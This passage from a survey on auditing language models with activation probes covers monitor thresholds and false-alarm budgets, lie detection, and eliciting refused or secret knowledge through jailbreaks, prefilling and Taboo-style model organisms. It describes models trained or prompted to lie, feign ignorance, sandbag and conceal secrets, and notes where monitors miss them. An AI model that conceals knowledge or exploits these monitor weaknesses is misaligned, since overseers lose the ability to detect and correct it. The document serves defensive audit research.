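| The probe's training examples miss some forms of the concept | The probe does badly on a form of the concept that the auditor left out of training on purpose |

An auditor needs some claims with known answers to tell whether the content is faint or the threshold is too strict. Suppose that lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 adds 200 verdicts. If five of them are wrong, the old threshold was stricter than necessary. If 60 are wrong, the content is faint and the probe is also overconfident, because a well-calibrated probe should get only 20 to 40 of 200 verdicts wrong when its confidence in them is between 0.8 and 0.9.

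In Dingeto's second scenario, a marketplace with customers, shops and items, probes recovered the values of some slots 55–72% of the time. That is far above chance for slots with ten or more possible values, so the content is there, but a probe with that accuracy will often fall short of 0.9. Before calling content faint, an auditor should try more training data, another layer and another way of fitting the probe, which made a large difference for the compliance probes.

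A short list is easy to overlook because it may not cause any abstentions. In the sandbox, the verbalizer fills a template from a closed vocabulary and every slot has its own probe, so no claim can fall outside the list, but a free-form explanation can mention anything. If the auditor counts only the claims that have a probe, coverage may look complete even when most of the explanation is unchecked. Decodability supervision doesn't solve this, since it gave no advantage on words outside its list.

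Gaps in the training examples are probably the most dangerous of these limits. With the others, an honest auditor abstains or can at least see that a probe is missing. But a probe trained without examples of some form of a concept may still return a confident "absent" for that form, which raises coverage.

### Examples for every kind of case

How many examples a probe needs depends on how well one form of the concept stands in for another, according to Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*. (The title uses "coverage" for this substitution between forms, not for the share of claims that an auditor can judge.)

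Checkervarty trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemma-3-27B for three concepts: high-stakes situations, harmful replies by an assistant, and replies that follow the user's instruction. The first two concepts each had four kinds of test conversation, and instruction-following had six. A reply can fail to follow an instruction by, for example, refusing a harmless request, contradicting a document the user supplied, or answering the previous question again. Four language models wrote the training conversations, and the probes were trained on between 10 and 590 of them.

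As the number of examples n grows, a probe's AUC climbs from a floor L towards a level U. Checkervarty fitted this curve:

AUC(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

Here k sets how steeply the fraction climbs, and m, the half-gain size, is the number of examples at which the probe has made half of its eventual improvement. The table gives medians for synthetic conversations.

| | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
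|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size over all learning curves | 22 | 22 | 164 |
| Half-gain size when all examples are of the tested kind | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| AUC on the other kinds after training on one kind | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Share of the improvement that remains without examples of the tested kind | 95% | 90% | 67% |

Instruction-following takes many more examples to learn than the other two concepts, mainly because examples of one kind of failure teach the probe little about the others. With examples of the right kind, 11 are enough for half of the gain, against 7 for the other concepts. If instruction-following were simply a harder concept, one would expect each kind of failure to need many examples. Checkervarty calculates that, on a logarithmic scale, the lack of transfer between kinds of failure accounts for 79% of the gap in half-gain size, or 66% with real conversations in place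 of synthetic ones.

Transfer between kinds of failure was also weaker on real conversations, with an AUC of 0.59 for instruction-following. A probe trained only on real cases of unjustified refusal performed close to chance on every other kind of failure. An auditor who took such a probe for a general detector of disobeyed instructions could use it to check thousands of replies and miss nearly every failure that wasn't a refusal.

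More examples of the same sort may not fix this. Probes trained on 590 conversations from the four language models had an average AUC of 0.71 when the prompt gave only a general description of instruction-following, and 0.84 when it described each of the six kinds.

Checkervarty also offers a rule for budgeting. Let K be the number of kinds and T the AUC on other kinds after training on one. The number of mixed examples that do the work of one example of the right kind is then roughly

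R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

R is 1 when the kinds substitute for each other perfectly (T = 1) and equals K when they don't substitute at all (T = 0.5). For real instruction data, K is 6 and T is 0.59, so the rule predicts an R of 5.1. The measured value was 4.7. A single kind needs about 17 real examples to reach half of the gain, so the rule predicts that a mixture needs about 87. In the experiment, it needed 75.

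The rule came within a factor of two of the measured R on 12 of 14 test sets with real examples, but on only 8 of 13 with synthetic ones. It is based on three concepts. For a third of the learning curves that rose at all, the uncertainty in m spans more than a factor of ten. An auditor must also list the kinds before using the rule, so it cannot reveal a kind that nobody thought of.

### Access to activations and the amount of data

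An outside auditor cannot fit a probe unless the developer shares the model's activations, which developers are reluctant to do. After OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the outside investigation consisted of three researchers who had six days at OpenAI's offices and could not query the main model involved. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes this case and measures how much access helps compared with more data or a larger probe.

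One of their three tasks is lie detection. In the training set, a user asks a model whether a simple statement is true, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city", and a system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The classifier receives the question and the reply but not the system prompt. Goyal and colleagues gave it between 100 and 3,000 transcripts and gradually widened its access, from the reply's text to the probabilities of the reply's words and then to hidden layers one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. They did this for four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

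Access to a first hidden layer raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More transcripts could make up for some of that access but not all of it. The AUC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Making the classifier 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

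The benefit of full access varied between models around these averages. The text of the reply alone gave an AUC of 0.91 for Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral, and full access raised this by 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. A rule about how much access auditors need that is based on one model could therefore be wrong for another.

Goyal and colleagues found that the same classifiers did worse on other kinds of lies. These included the model denying that it knows the answer to a dangerous question, deliberately picking a wrong option, and giving a false description of itself. With the most data and full access, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and it was near chance for the deliberately wrong options. Using more than about 560 transcripts usually made transfer slightly worse, although performance on the original kind of lie kept improving.

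Goyal and colleagues suspect that the hidden layers partly reflect the system prompt's instruction to lie, which is absent in most of the new settings. That seems plausible, and it resembles the earlier finding that probes for sandbagging relied on passages in the prompt. The figures of 0.98 and 0.99 apply to lies told on instruction, so an auditor can't rely on them to predict how many lies of other kinds the same classifier would catch. Collecting more transcripts of instructed lies would not make the classifier better at catching those other kinds.

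### Rare content

The supervised sandbox model made no false claims for the detector to catch, but Dingeto's larger test included some. For this test, Dingeto further trained Pythia-160M, a small public language model that had learned from ordinary text, using a list of 64 common content words. Each claim was that a certain word occurs in the last 64 tokens before the reading point, which a program can check exactly. On the supervised model, fresh probes ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.965 and flagged false claims with a recall of 0.93 and a precision of 0.87. The AUC was 0.823 on a control model without decodability supervision.

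Dingeto gives no coverage figure for this test because the base rate is 1.5%, presumably the share of such passages that contain a given word from the list. In the sandbox, every story has a name and the probe identifies which of 20 it is, whereas on Pythia the probe detects whether one particular word is present, and it nearly always isn't. A useless probe that ignored the activation and always gave "present" a probability of 0.015 would give "absent" 0.985, which exceeds the 0.9 threshold every time, so its coverage would be 100%. A useful probe might hardly ever reach 0.9 for "present" because the base rate is so low.

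The precision of 0.87 also depends on the mix of claims. About 56% of the words that the verbalizer stated on the supervised model were false. If the monitor faced the same mix, then out of 1,000 claims, 560 were false and the monitor caught 521 of them. A precision of 0.87 then implies about 78 wrong flags among the 440 true claims, a false-positive rate of about 18%. That rate is tolerable when more than half of the claims are false, but in a search for something rare, most flags would be wrong.

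Suppose an auditor screens 10,000 texts for content that appears in 1.5% of them, with 93% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

- 150 texts contain the content, and the auditor catches about 140 of them.
- 9,850 texts don't contain it, and the auditor wrongly flags about 99 of them.
- Precision is 140 of 239, or about 59%.

A false-positive rate of 18% would produce more than 1,700 wrong flags and reduce precision to about 7%. The auditor would need a false-positive rate of about 0.2% to bring precision back to 87%.

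### Choosing an operating point

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) measures how many real cases high-AUC probes detect when thresholds are fixed in advance to keep false alarms within 5% or 10%.

| Task | AUC | Detected with a 5% budget | Detected with a 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| Requests that the model will refuse | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
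| Agents that follow an injected instruction | 0.922 | 0% | 11% |
| Web agents that fail their task | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

The monitors in the first two rows combine activations with features of the text, and the others use activations alone. An injected instruction is a command hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. For that task, the AUC is for single attempts, while the detection rates are for whole cases of up to ten attempts each. Even allowing for this difference, the gap is large. The AUC is above 0.92, but none of the 38 real cases was detected with the stricter budget.

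Whole cases matter because an operator has to deal with each false alarm, and one task can offer many chances for one. If a harmless task gives the monitor n independent chances, each with a false-positive rate p, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 5% and n = 10, that is 40.1%. Similarly, if an explanation makes five independent claims, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the monitor would flag at least one claim in an entirely true explanation 22.6% of the time. Claims in one explanation are unlikely to be independent, so the real figure could lie anywhere between 5% and 25%, and the auditor has to measure it on whole explanations.

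Gao's last row has no detection rates because there were too few harmless cases to set a threshold. Suppose an auditor sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. The true false-alarm rate can exceed 5% only if all m cases score below the top 5% of harmless cases, which has probability 0.95^m. This probability first drops below 5% at m = 59, so the auditor needs 59 harmless cases to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. For a 10% limit, the auditor needs 29. Gao had 23 for the web agents, so the monitor abstained altogether, and Gao rightly doesn't count the resulting lack of false alarms as a success.

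By the same reasoning, we can conclude little from the sandbox's 100% precision on 27 flags, which is compatible with a long-run precision of about 90%. If the flags are independent and one in ten would be wrong in the long run, there is still a 6% chance that all 27 would be correct.

Using separate thresholds for "present" and "absent" requires two sets of known cases. With an error budget of 5% for each, an auditor can certify the "present" threshold using 59 texts without the content and the "absent" threshold using 59 texts with it. For a word that occurs in 1.5% of passages, the auditor would need to search about 3,900 random passages to find 59 that contain it, and then repeat the search for the other words on the list.

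Even with enough known cases, a probe may be poor at separating harmless cases from real ones. The monitor for predicting refusals had 372 harmless calibration cases, far more than the minimum, and still missed 28% of real cases with the 5% budget. In an exploratory test, Gao retrained the refusal probe to do well at low false-alarm rates. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection with the 10% budget rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. An auditor choosing between the two probes by AUC would have kept the original, which was worse with the 10% budget. However, a similar attempt for the 5% budget lowered detection from 72% to 57%.

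A threshold can also fail when the audit cases differ from those used to set it. For a monitor that detects injected instructions, calibration on 100 harmless cases implied a false-alarm rate below 9% with 95% confidence. On the test set, the monitor flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases, or 19%. A result that bad would have had about a 0.2% chance of occurring if both sets had come from the same population. The two sets contained different user tasks from the same benchmark, and the model was the same.

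None of the four monitors met Gao's requirements for a valid alarm, which included detecting at least 80% of real cases with each budget. The 80% threshold was Gao's own choice, and the two tests on agents were small, so these results don't show that probes generally fail as alarms. On high-stakes requests, adding activations to the text features raised detection with the 5% budget from 38% to 64%, a large gain, though the monitor still missed 36% of the cases.

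## Finding content a model holds but does not state

In the sandbox and on Pythia, a program could check every claim against the text. With hidden content, the auditor starts from an answer that is wrong, evasive or missing, and has to work out why, with four main possibilities to consider.

| Case | What the model outputs when asked | Evidence for this case |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, although the activations favour the right one | A false answer | A probe ranks the right answer above wrong ones for the same question, and shared no facts with that question in training |
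| Refusal | "I can't help with that" | Different jailbreaks draw out similar answers, and the version of the model from before refusal training gives them too |
| Trained secret | A denial or an evasion | The model's other outputs depend on the content it denies having |
| Ignorance | A guess, or "I don't know" | Every method fails, although the same methods succeed on similar facts that the model does state |

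The cases can overlap. For instance, some Chinese models that censor political topics refuse one question and answer the next falsely. Ignorance is the hardest case to establish, because probes and jailbreaks can also fail when the model holds the content but it is hard to reach.

### The "quirky" models of 2023

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built an early testbed for the first case in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They wrote 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers and fine-tuned eight open models on each, which gave 96 models. These models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, such as 447 when the true sum is 347.

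Mallen and colleagues fitted linear probes on prompts with "Alice" and applied them to prompts with "Bob". In the training prompts the right answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to track either. The prompts with "Bob" show which one it has learned. They scored each probe by how much of a gap it closed:

gap recovered = (probe's AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUC, measured against the truth, of a probe trained to predict the erroneous answers. The ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained and tested on truthful prompts. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between the two. A contrast pair is the same prompt with each of two possible answers attached. In a harder test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of the questions with "Alice" and tested on the hardest quarter with "Bob". The floor there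 was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe had an AUC of 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap.

Probes on middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's false output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose above-chance AUC was within 5% of the best layer's. An auditor can apply this rule without examples of false answers.

They also tried to detect untruthful answers without labelled examples of them. They collected the probe outputs from all layers on easy questions with "Alice" and flagged any prompt whose outputs lay far from that group. This method separated hard questions with "Bob" from hard questions with "Alice" with an AUC of up to 0.95. It was less accurate on the datasets where the model had barely learned the errors, which suggests it detected more than the change of name. An auditor can't determine the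 right answer from an anomaly alone.

These results are probably optimistic. The fine-tuning run that taught the errors also trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice", so computing the true answer remained useful. Even random directions, once oriented on the easy questions, matched the true answer slightly more often than the model's output. On Mistral 7B, replacing a single prompt template with a mixture lowered the average over all methods from 63% to 41%, although logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%.

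### Facts that ordinary models hold but get wrong

Nobody planted errors in the models that Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, studied. They asked whether ordinary language models hold more facts than their answers show, and for that they needed a definition of knowledge that applies equally to outputs and activations. Theirs is based on ranking. For one question, take all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Then

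K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

The score can be computed from anything in the model. External scores use only the probabilities the model assigns to words, such as the probability of generating the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is right. Internal scores can also use activations. The paper's internal score is a linear probe applied to the model's activations for the question together with a candidate answer. A model has hidden knowledge if the average K is clearly higher with an internal score than with every external one.

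In the paper's example, Gemma 2 9B is asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine.

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
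| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs, and only the probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight. But its scores are all below 0.5, and an auditor who used thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 would abstain on "Volvo Buses" and wrongly reject "Volvo". A high K therefore shows that the activations can be used to rank correct answers above incorrect ones, but not that the probe can confidently classify any single answer.

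The main experiment had about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each one, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers and had a language model judge them. K was higher with the probe than with any external score for every model and every type of question. The average gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama, or 40% overall. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, a larger model, the gap was 12.5%. These are relative differences, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%.

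For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to the candidates by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong one on 9% of all questions, although the model had never generated it. The probe is unlikely to be merely detecting which answer did not come from the model, since the correct examples in its training were the model's own first choices.

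They call their estimate a lower bound because they tried only one kind of probe, and a better one might find more. But other features of the design could make the estimate too high. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but they tested only three. The probe was also trained on labelled examples, which the external scores lacked, although no person, company or work appeared in both the training and the test questions. Finally, the definition covers all phrasings of a question, but they used only one phrasing per question.

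The gap is also much larger than the gain in accuracy from using the probe to choose answers. Selecting the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%.

### Error or ignorance

A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly may only be detecting easy questions. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training probes to predict one model's correctness from a different model's activations. If Llama's activations predict Qwen's mistakes as well as Qwen's own do, the probe on Qwen has found nothing specific to Qwen.

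Ashuach and colleagues found that, on full test sets, other models' activations mostly predicted whether a model would answer correctly about as well as its own did. The three models they compared were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a signal that predicts one model's success usually predicts another's. They then scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematical ones. A model's activations do seem to carry some information about its factual recall that other models' activations lack, but this is a small part of what such probes pick up.

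Gekhman and colleagues avoid the problem of easy questions because K compares answers to the same question. But some answers may be more plausible than others to any well-trained model. To claim that a particular model holds a fact, an auditor should also run the probe on another model's activations for the same candidate answers, as Ashuach and colleagues did for whole questions.

Two other results show that ignorance is difficult to diagnose from activations. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that a model produces a false answer based on a strong association through nearly the same internal steps as a true one, so activations are better evidence of whether the model is recalling something than of whether it is right. *GRADE* (2026) reports that irrelevant changes, such as changes to the input's length and style, also shift the activations used to detect missing knowledge.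 A finding of ignorance is more convincing when the auditor keeps length and style constant and shows that the same probe works on comparable facts the model states correctly.

### Answers a model refuses to give

When a model refuses a question, it gives no answer to compare with its activations. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) obtained answers by jailbreaking three models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. They asked for numbers that the models tend to withhold, such as the average IQ of a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. One jailbreak gave five worked examples before the question, and the other told the model to play an unfiltered character.

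Shrivastava and Holtzman then fit a linear regression to predict these answers from the model's activations. They took each activation from the last token of a harmless sentence, "This document describes [entity]", with the country or occupation filled in. The correlation between predicted and actual answers exceeded 0.8 across the models for a country's average IQ. For occupations, it was around 0.7 for most attributes on the largest model and often around 0.6 on the two smaller ones. These scores are from the best layer in each case, and searching over layers tends to inflate a score.

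The probe predicts what the model would output, whether or not it is true, and many of these questions have no reliable true answer. It is also unclear whether the model stores an IQ figure for each country. Its activations probably encode how rich a country is, and if the jailbroken answers follow wealth, a probe that detects wealth will predict them well. Some of the answer may also form only in response to the jailbreak. Using activations from the five-example jailbreak prompt instead of the harmless sentence raised the correlation by more than 0.1 in nearly all cases.

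One group of questions was about invented people. The models gave numbers for these too, and probes predicted those numbers less well. So an answer obtained by a jailbreak is, on its own, weak evidence that the model knows something.

For each of the three models, Shrivastava and Holtzman also tested whether probes transfer from the base version to the version trained to follow instructions and refuse. Base models usually answer without a jailbreak. The probes were fitted on the base model's activations and answers, then applied unchanged to the refusing model's activations. For many attributes, especially of countries, they predicted the jailbroken answers about as well as probes fitted on the refusing model itself. Transfer was much worse for political figures and invented names, where probes fitted on the refusing model were often poor too.

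A frozen probe can transfer like this only if the relevant direction has stayed roughly the same. For these attributes, refusal training changed what the model writes but left the representation largely intact. Developers therefore cannot treat refusals as evidence that dangerous content is gone from the model. The base model is a practical source of labels for auditors if the developer shares it.

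Shrivastava and Holtzman also argue that the refusing model uses the decoded values. They had it compare up to 15,000 random pairs of entities, asking for example which of two occupations has the higher average IQ, and computed a ranking from its answers. On the largest model, the rankings of occupations by IQ and by share of women each had a correlation above 0.7 with the probe's predictions. But they needed a jailbreak to get these comparisons too, and they did not test whether altering the activations changed the answers. They suggest that the values may influence advice the model gives without a jailbreak, but they did not test this.

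### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built a benchmark for the third case. They trained three kinds of model organism, each of which uses a piece of information but denies having it.

- The Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", and never outputs the word itself. The word is absent from its training data as well, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give. They trained versions of Gemma 2 9B on three words.
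- The coded-instruction model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, receives a question together with a second instruction in Base64, an encoding that looks like random letters. It follows the instruction, for instance by answering in the form of a telegram, but will not reveal it.
- The user-gender model gives advice that fits a woman (or, in another version, a man) and denies knowing the user's gender. It is also based on Gemma 2 9B.

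Cywiński and colleagues used a small language model as the auditor. They told it what kind of secret to look for, showed it one prompt and one reply, and had it guess the secret. They then gave it extra evidence from one elicitation method at a time and measured how much its guesses improved. The auditor got one guess at the Taboo word, which could be any word, and chose between two options for gender. It got five guesses at the coded instruction, and GPT-4 scored the best one by how close its meaning was to the actual instruction. The auditor for this task had to be a model that cannot decode Base64, because otherwise it could have read the secret in the prompt.

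Some methods need only text. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In user-persona sampling, the model writes the user's turns. Training on the assistant's replies may not have taught it to withhold the secret there. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with examples of assistants that reveal secrets.

The other methods use activations. The logit lens treats an activation from a middle layer as if it came from the last one, and lists the words the model would then predict. Embedding similarity lists the words whose input vectors are closest to the activation. A sparse autoencoder picks out unusually active features, and the auditor receives either the words closest to them or their written descriptions. Fuzzing adds random noise to the activations to try to disrupt the concealment.

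The table shows the auditor's scores, in percent, when the prompt demands the secret directly.

| Evidence given to the auditor | Taboo word | Coded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Embedding similarity | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Autoencoder, descriptions | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| Autoencoder, words | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |
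| Fuzzing | 1.4 | 16.8 | 57.1 |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 1.5 | 18.0 | 56.1 |
| Prefilled reply | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| User persona | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

Prefilling and the user persona outperformed the other methods by a wide margin on the coded instruction and the user's gender, and neither requires access to activations. Every method failed on the Taboo word. Cywiński and colleagues attribute the text methods' failure to training that strongly suppresses the English word, and success improved notably when they asked for the word in another language.

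Activations helped little here for a different reason. A model can decline to name a word without computing which word it is, so the content may be missing from the activations that the auditor reads. Activations helped more on ordinary requests for a hint, where the model needs the word. The auditor guessed the word 42% of the time from the hint alone and about 85% of the time when also given words from the logit lens, embedding similarity or the autoencoder. Applying the same methods to the base model's activations lowered the auditor's score, so the extra evidence came from the fine-tuned model.

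Results also depend on which position is read. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested verbalizers on twelve Taboo models. In one setting, the explanations named the hidden word at 21% of positions in the user's message and 15% of positions in the reply.

With ordinary prompts, the best activation-based method depended on the secret. For the coded instruction, embedding similarity worked best, raising the score from 24% to 49%, while the logit lens lowered it to 19%. For gender, autoencoder descriptions worked best, raising the score from 52% to 85%. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of secret to expect would not know which method to trust.

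In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and user-gender models almost entirely on material about their secrets. This biased the activations towards the secrets and made activation-based methods look unrealistically good on the Taboo model, so they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation. They also concede that a person who questioned these models over several turns might well uncover the secrets without any special method.

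### Concealment in larger models

The text methods require the auditor to suspect what to ask about. *Seamless Deception* (Ashok, Armstrong and May, 2026) looked for signs of concealment in a model's writing on unrelated subjects. The researchers made models feign ignorance of one topic, such as athletes or wars, and had them write short stories. A classifier then predicted from the stories, not the activations, whether the model was concealing anything.

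Detection accuracy depended on how the concealment was produced. When further training had changed the model's weights, accuracy was above 95%, even if the classifier's training data included neither the model nor the topic. These models wrote less fluently and repeated themselves more, and the classifier may have detected only those differences. Concealment was harder to detect when it came from a hidden prompt that told the model to feign ignorance. For models of around 8 billion parameters, accuracy was then at most 73% when the classifier had been trained on the audited model's own stories, and usually no better than chance when it had not. Ten graduate students reached 70% on a model with changed weights and 64% on one with a hidden prompt, but they often disagreed about individual stories.

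Accuracy fell to chance on Llama3-70B, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, even with training on stories from the same model. In the Qwen3 family, hidden prompts became harder to detect as model size increased from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, while changed weights remained easy to detect at every size.

The paper's subtitle states that larger models are better at concealing knowledge. The experiments support this only for concealment by a hidden prompt and for this type of classifier, which gave every story from the large models the same label. They don't show that knowledge is harder to find in the activations of large models. Ashok and colleagues recommend giving auditors the weights so that they can run the model without the hidden prompt. Running it without the prompt would not help with a secret trained into the weights.

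### Secrets without a contrast

Cywiński and colleagues did not include a supervised probe among the methods they compared, and an ordinary one would not have worked for two of their three secrets. A probe learns from differences between positive and negative examples. Such differences exist for facts, because a question has right and wrong answers, for refused numbers, which vary from country to country, and for the coded instruction, which changes from prompt to prompt. But the Taboo model's word, for example, is "gold" in every conversation, so every activation from that model has the same label.

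If the label is always "gold", a probe fitted on the data learns nothing from the activations. The penalty is the average of −log p, and the fit can drive it towards zero without using the activation. With w = 0 and b = 10, for example, p is 0.99995 for any input. The probe would also output "gold" for a model whose word is "moon".

The auditor therefore needs a contrast from another source, such as other models with different secrets. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, 20 models concealed five concepts between them, so the labels varied across models. But if each secret has only one model, a probe can score perfectly on new prompts by detecting an accidental feature of that model's fine-tuning instead of the secret. A fair test needs several models for each secret and has to evaluate the probe on models that were not used to fit it. In a real audit, the auditor would probably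 have to train those models first.

Another option is to compare the model with its base model. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for 21 Taboo models, using a method that groups similar activations into regions. The researchers ran each Taboo model and its base model on the same 500 transcripts, took the activations at two fixed formatting tokens before each reply, and kept the regions that contained activations only from the Taboo model. They then ranked the whole vocabulary, rather than a list of suspected words, by similarity to the average activation in each region. The secret word was in the top four for at least one region in 17 of the 21 models, and it came first for at least one region in 12. But fine-tuning teaches a model more than the secret word, so some regions may reflect the habit of giving hints, and an auditor who found several regions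 would have to choose between them.

A third option is to fit the probe on ordinary texts, some about gold and some not, and apply it to the model with the secret. This requires no other models, but it assumes that activations when a model withholds the word "gold" resemble activations when a model processes text about gold. The auditor can check this assumption only on a model whose secret is already known.

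### How a closed list flatters the result

Probes on ordinary texts and probes on models with known secrets can only test words that the auditor has thought of. If the auditor lists five candidates and one of them is the secret, guessing succeeds 20% of the time, and even a poor method can do far better.

An auditing method might rank 20,000 words by how strongly a model's activations suggest them, when the true secret is "gold". In an open search, the auditor reports the top-ranked word. With a closed list of five candidates, the auditor reports whichever candidate ranks highest. If the four wrong candidates are random words, the auditor reports "gold" as long as it ranks above those four.

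| Rank of "gold" among 20,000 words | Open search | Five candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Correct |
| 200 | Wrong | 0.99^4 = 96% correct |
| 4,000 | Wrong | 0.80^4 = 41% correct |

When the secret ranks 200th, the activations point more strongly to 199 other words, yet the closed test still succeeds 96% of the time. At rank 4,000, the method is almost useless for discovery but still scores twice the chance rate on the closed test. The score also depends on the wrong candidates. The test would be much harder if they were "silver", "medal", "ring" and "coin", since the hints for "gold" fit those words too.

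These figures also assume that the secret is on the list. If it is on the list only half the time, 96% becomes 48%, and in the other half of cases the auditor names a wrong word. The auditor therefore needs an option to answer "none of these", with a threshold set using models whose secret is known to be off the list.

Comparisons between published scores also need to account for chance. Random guessing would score 50% on the user-gender task, but the Taboo auditor has the whole vocabulary to choose from, so 85% on Taboo is much harder to reach by guessing than 87% on user gender. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), a study of how secret words leak into a model's writing, uses both kinds of test. One allows up to 20 open-ended guesses at the word, and the other is a choice between two texts, where chance is 50%.

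The number of models matters more than the number of prompts. A hundred prompts to the same model all concern one secret, so if that secret is "gold", a method biased towards "gold" would be right every time. With five candidates, a random guess has a 20% chance of being right for one model. The chance of guessing right for three models with independently chosen secrets is 0.8%.

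## Finding content that nobody listed in advance

The methods in the last section all began with a suspicion about what the model was hiding, such as a word, an instruction or the user's gender. A supervised probe also needs labelled examples, and it can detect only the property they are labelled for.

An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. A probe could have tested whether the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, but only if someone had thought of that explanation first. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found this explanation by reading a verbalizer's descriptions of the model's activations. In one transcript, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the prompt reached the word "vodka". Across five transcripts,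 each involving a different language, the descriptions repeatedly named the language the model was about to switch to and rarely named any other foreign language. The researchers used these descriptions to trace the problem to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not.

### How a natural-language autoencoder works

Verbalizers are hard to train because nobody has a set of correct descriptions for them to learn from. A natural-language autoencoder avoids this by pairing the verbalizer with a second network, the reconstructor, which has to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

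1. The target model reads a text, and the researchers take the activation h at one layer and position.
2. The verbalizer, a modified copy of the target model, receives h in the place where a word's input vector would normally go. It writes a description z of up to a few hundred tokens.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the target model's layers up to the one that produced h, reads z and outputs an estimate ĥ.
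4. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the two vectors.

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error. If h and ĥ both have length 1, the squared distance between them equals 2 − 2cos(h, ĥ), so reducing the error is the same as increasing the cosine, which measures how closely their directions agree.

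This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both networks on text summaries from another Claude model, then penalised the verbalizer for moving far from that style. In early experiments without the summaries, the text became garbled in some runs while reconstruction kept improving.

They measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always guesses the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. Dingeto uses a normalized score instead:

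r = (cos(h, ĥ) − floor) / (1 − floor)

The floor is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations they don't belong to. With a cosine of 0.80 and a floor of 0.20, for example, r is 0.75. An r of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than chance, and an r of 1 means it is perfect.

### Use in audits

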